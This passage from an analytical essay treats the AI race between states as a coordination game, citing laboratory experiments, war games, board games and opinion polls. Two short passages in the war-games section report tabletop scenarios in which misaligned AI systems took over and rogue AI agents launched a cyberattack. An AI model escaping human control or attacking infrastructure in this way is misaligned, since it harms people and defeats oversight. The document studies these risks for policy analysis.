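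The effect of communication depends on who can send messages. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, found that in a game with a less risky alternative, as in a stag hunt, two-way messages always led to the better equilibrium, while one-way messages did not always do so. One likely reason is that a player who only sends messages gets no assurance from the other side. In coordination games that also included a cooperative strategy, one-way messages helped, and two-way messages were less reliable.

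Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three games in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*. In each game, both players earned 45 if they both hunted stag, and hunting stag was the better choice only if a player thought the other was more than 80 percent likely to do the same. A player who hunted stag alone earned 40, 20 or 12 less than by playing safe, depending on the game. The larger this loss, the more likely groups were to settle on the worse outcome as they gained experience.

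Higher stakes may therefore not make governments more careful. If V and K both became ten times as large, the crossover risk and the critical belief would stay the same, but a government that doubted its rival would have ten times as much to lose by trusting it. More danger or better inspections might still help, because they would lower the critical belief. In pooled data from eight stag hunt experiments, players chose stag more often when the critical belief was lower, although a critical belief below 50 percent did not guarantee that most of them would.

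### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the running example, racing brings a fixed risk. A real race may become dangerous only beyond some level of capability, and nobody knows where that level is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied a similar problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Groups of ten players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a catastrophe that would cost everyone. Most groups succeeded when they knew how much was enough, and it made little difference whether they knew how bad the catastrophe would be. But cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain about the amount needed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments with the same result, and adds that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than having no threshold.

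A simplified example shows how uncertainty about the required total can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten players must contribute 100 units between them, at a cost of 1 per unit, and each loses 30 if the total falls short. If everyone gives 10, a player who holds back one unit saves 1 and loses 30. Now suppose the required total could be anything between 50 and 150 with equal probability. Holding back one unit then raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, so the player saves 1 and loses 0.30 on average, while the group as a whole loses 3.

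This is a serious problem for the stag hunt reading of AI, because a state rarely faces a single choice between stopping and racing. It can instead train a slightly larger model or skip one safety test, and each small step adds little risk, as with a single unsafe round in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. A treaty with a definite limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, could restore the known threshold. The limit would not have to match the real danger exactly, but every member would have to believe that breaking it would end the treaty.

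### War games

War games put officials and experts into invented crises. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* counts hundreds of them, though not all concern racing. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which a total of 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND scenario in which American players learned that China had begun a 200-billion-dollar programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind than about a threat to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who stressed the danger were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

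These players had the same facts about China but weighed q, K and V differently, and they split much as the crossover formula predicts. But they all advised one side, so nobody found out whether China would have accepted an understanding.

Two tabletop exercises based on scenarios from the AI Futures Project, which one player described afterwards, did include the other side. In one, a worried American government proposed a pause, and China accepted because it would probably have lost otherwise. In the other, China was worried, but the United States was ahead and dismissed the danger. China had nothing to offer it, and misaligned AI systems took over. One run of each is weak evidence, but the contrast fits the earlier calculation, in which the government with the lower estimate of the risk decides the outcome.

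In the simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. A real loss of control might therefore not raise governments' estimates of q, because each could mistake the accident for an attack by its rival and race harder.

In the board game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies for four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), which also reports that companies tend to put safety second and that governments sometimes use force when they fall behind. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and researchers, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China within an hour. The moderator ruled that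 this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. In 2024, the game's designers drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They found that races were destabilising, and that teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

The moderators of these games decide how dangerous racing is and what an export ban leads to, so the results are evidence of how experienced people reason under pressure, but not of which game the real states are in.

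### A state is not one mind

Nearly every model of the race gives each state one set of payoffs, although presidents, generals, companies and voters would not agree on what victory is worth. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues list this simplification among their model's limitations. They describe "nested games" inside each country, such as the American parties' contest for the presidency every four years, which can reward short-term decisions that harm the country later.

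The crossover formula still applies, but with the decision-maker's values. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, leaders give half weight to anything that happens after they leave office.

| Who decides | V | K | Crossover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state in the running example | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A voter who gains little from national supremacy | 0.2 | 9 | 2% |
| A leader who expects victory while in office and a catastrophe only later | 1 | 4.5 | 18% |
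| A leader who expects victory only after leaving office, but a catastrophe at any time | 0.5 | 9 | 5% |
| A company that can lose only as much as it could win | 1 | 1 | 50% |

If everyone agrees that the risk is 15 percent, the voter wants a mutual pause, while the company and the leader who expects a quick victory want to race even if the rival stops. A foreign government that sees this country race might conclude that the country is in a prisoner's dilemma, which would be true of its leader but not of its voters. Because their job is to prevent defeat, generals may demand more proof of the rival's restraint.

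The estimate of q also depends on who supplies it. Companies know most about their own systems, but they benefit from government support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues that describes technology companies as power brokers in the US-China race. The players in RAND's 2025 scenario faced this problem when they had to judge whether a company's claim to have built AGI was true.

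American voters seem worried about AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll, 53 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity someday. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, conducted polling cited by Roussel and colleagues in which 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

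These answers suggest a high K and perhaps a high q, but they do not show which game voters think their country is in. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want to slow down only if China does, or regardless of what China does. The polls also do not show how much people care about AI compared with prices or health care, which affects whether politicians will act on their views.

Roussel and colleagues argue that public concern and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024 show that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. But the US government later shifted towards speed while the public remained worried, which suggests that governments do not so readily come to share voters' concern.

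Disagreement at home also weakens a rival's trust in American promises, because the next president may revoke them. Broad public support for restraint would make such promises more credible, but only if voters would punish a president who broke them.
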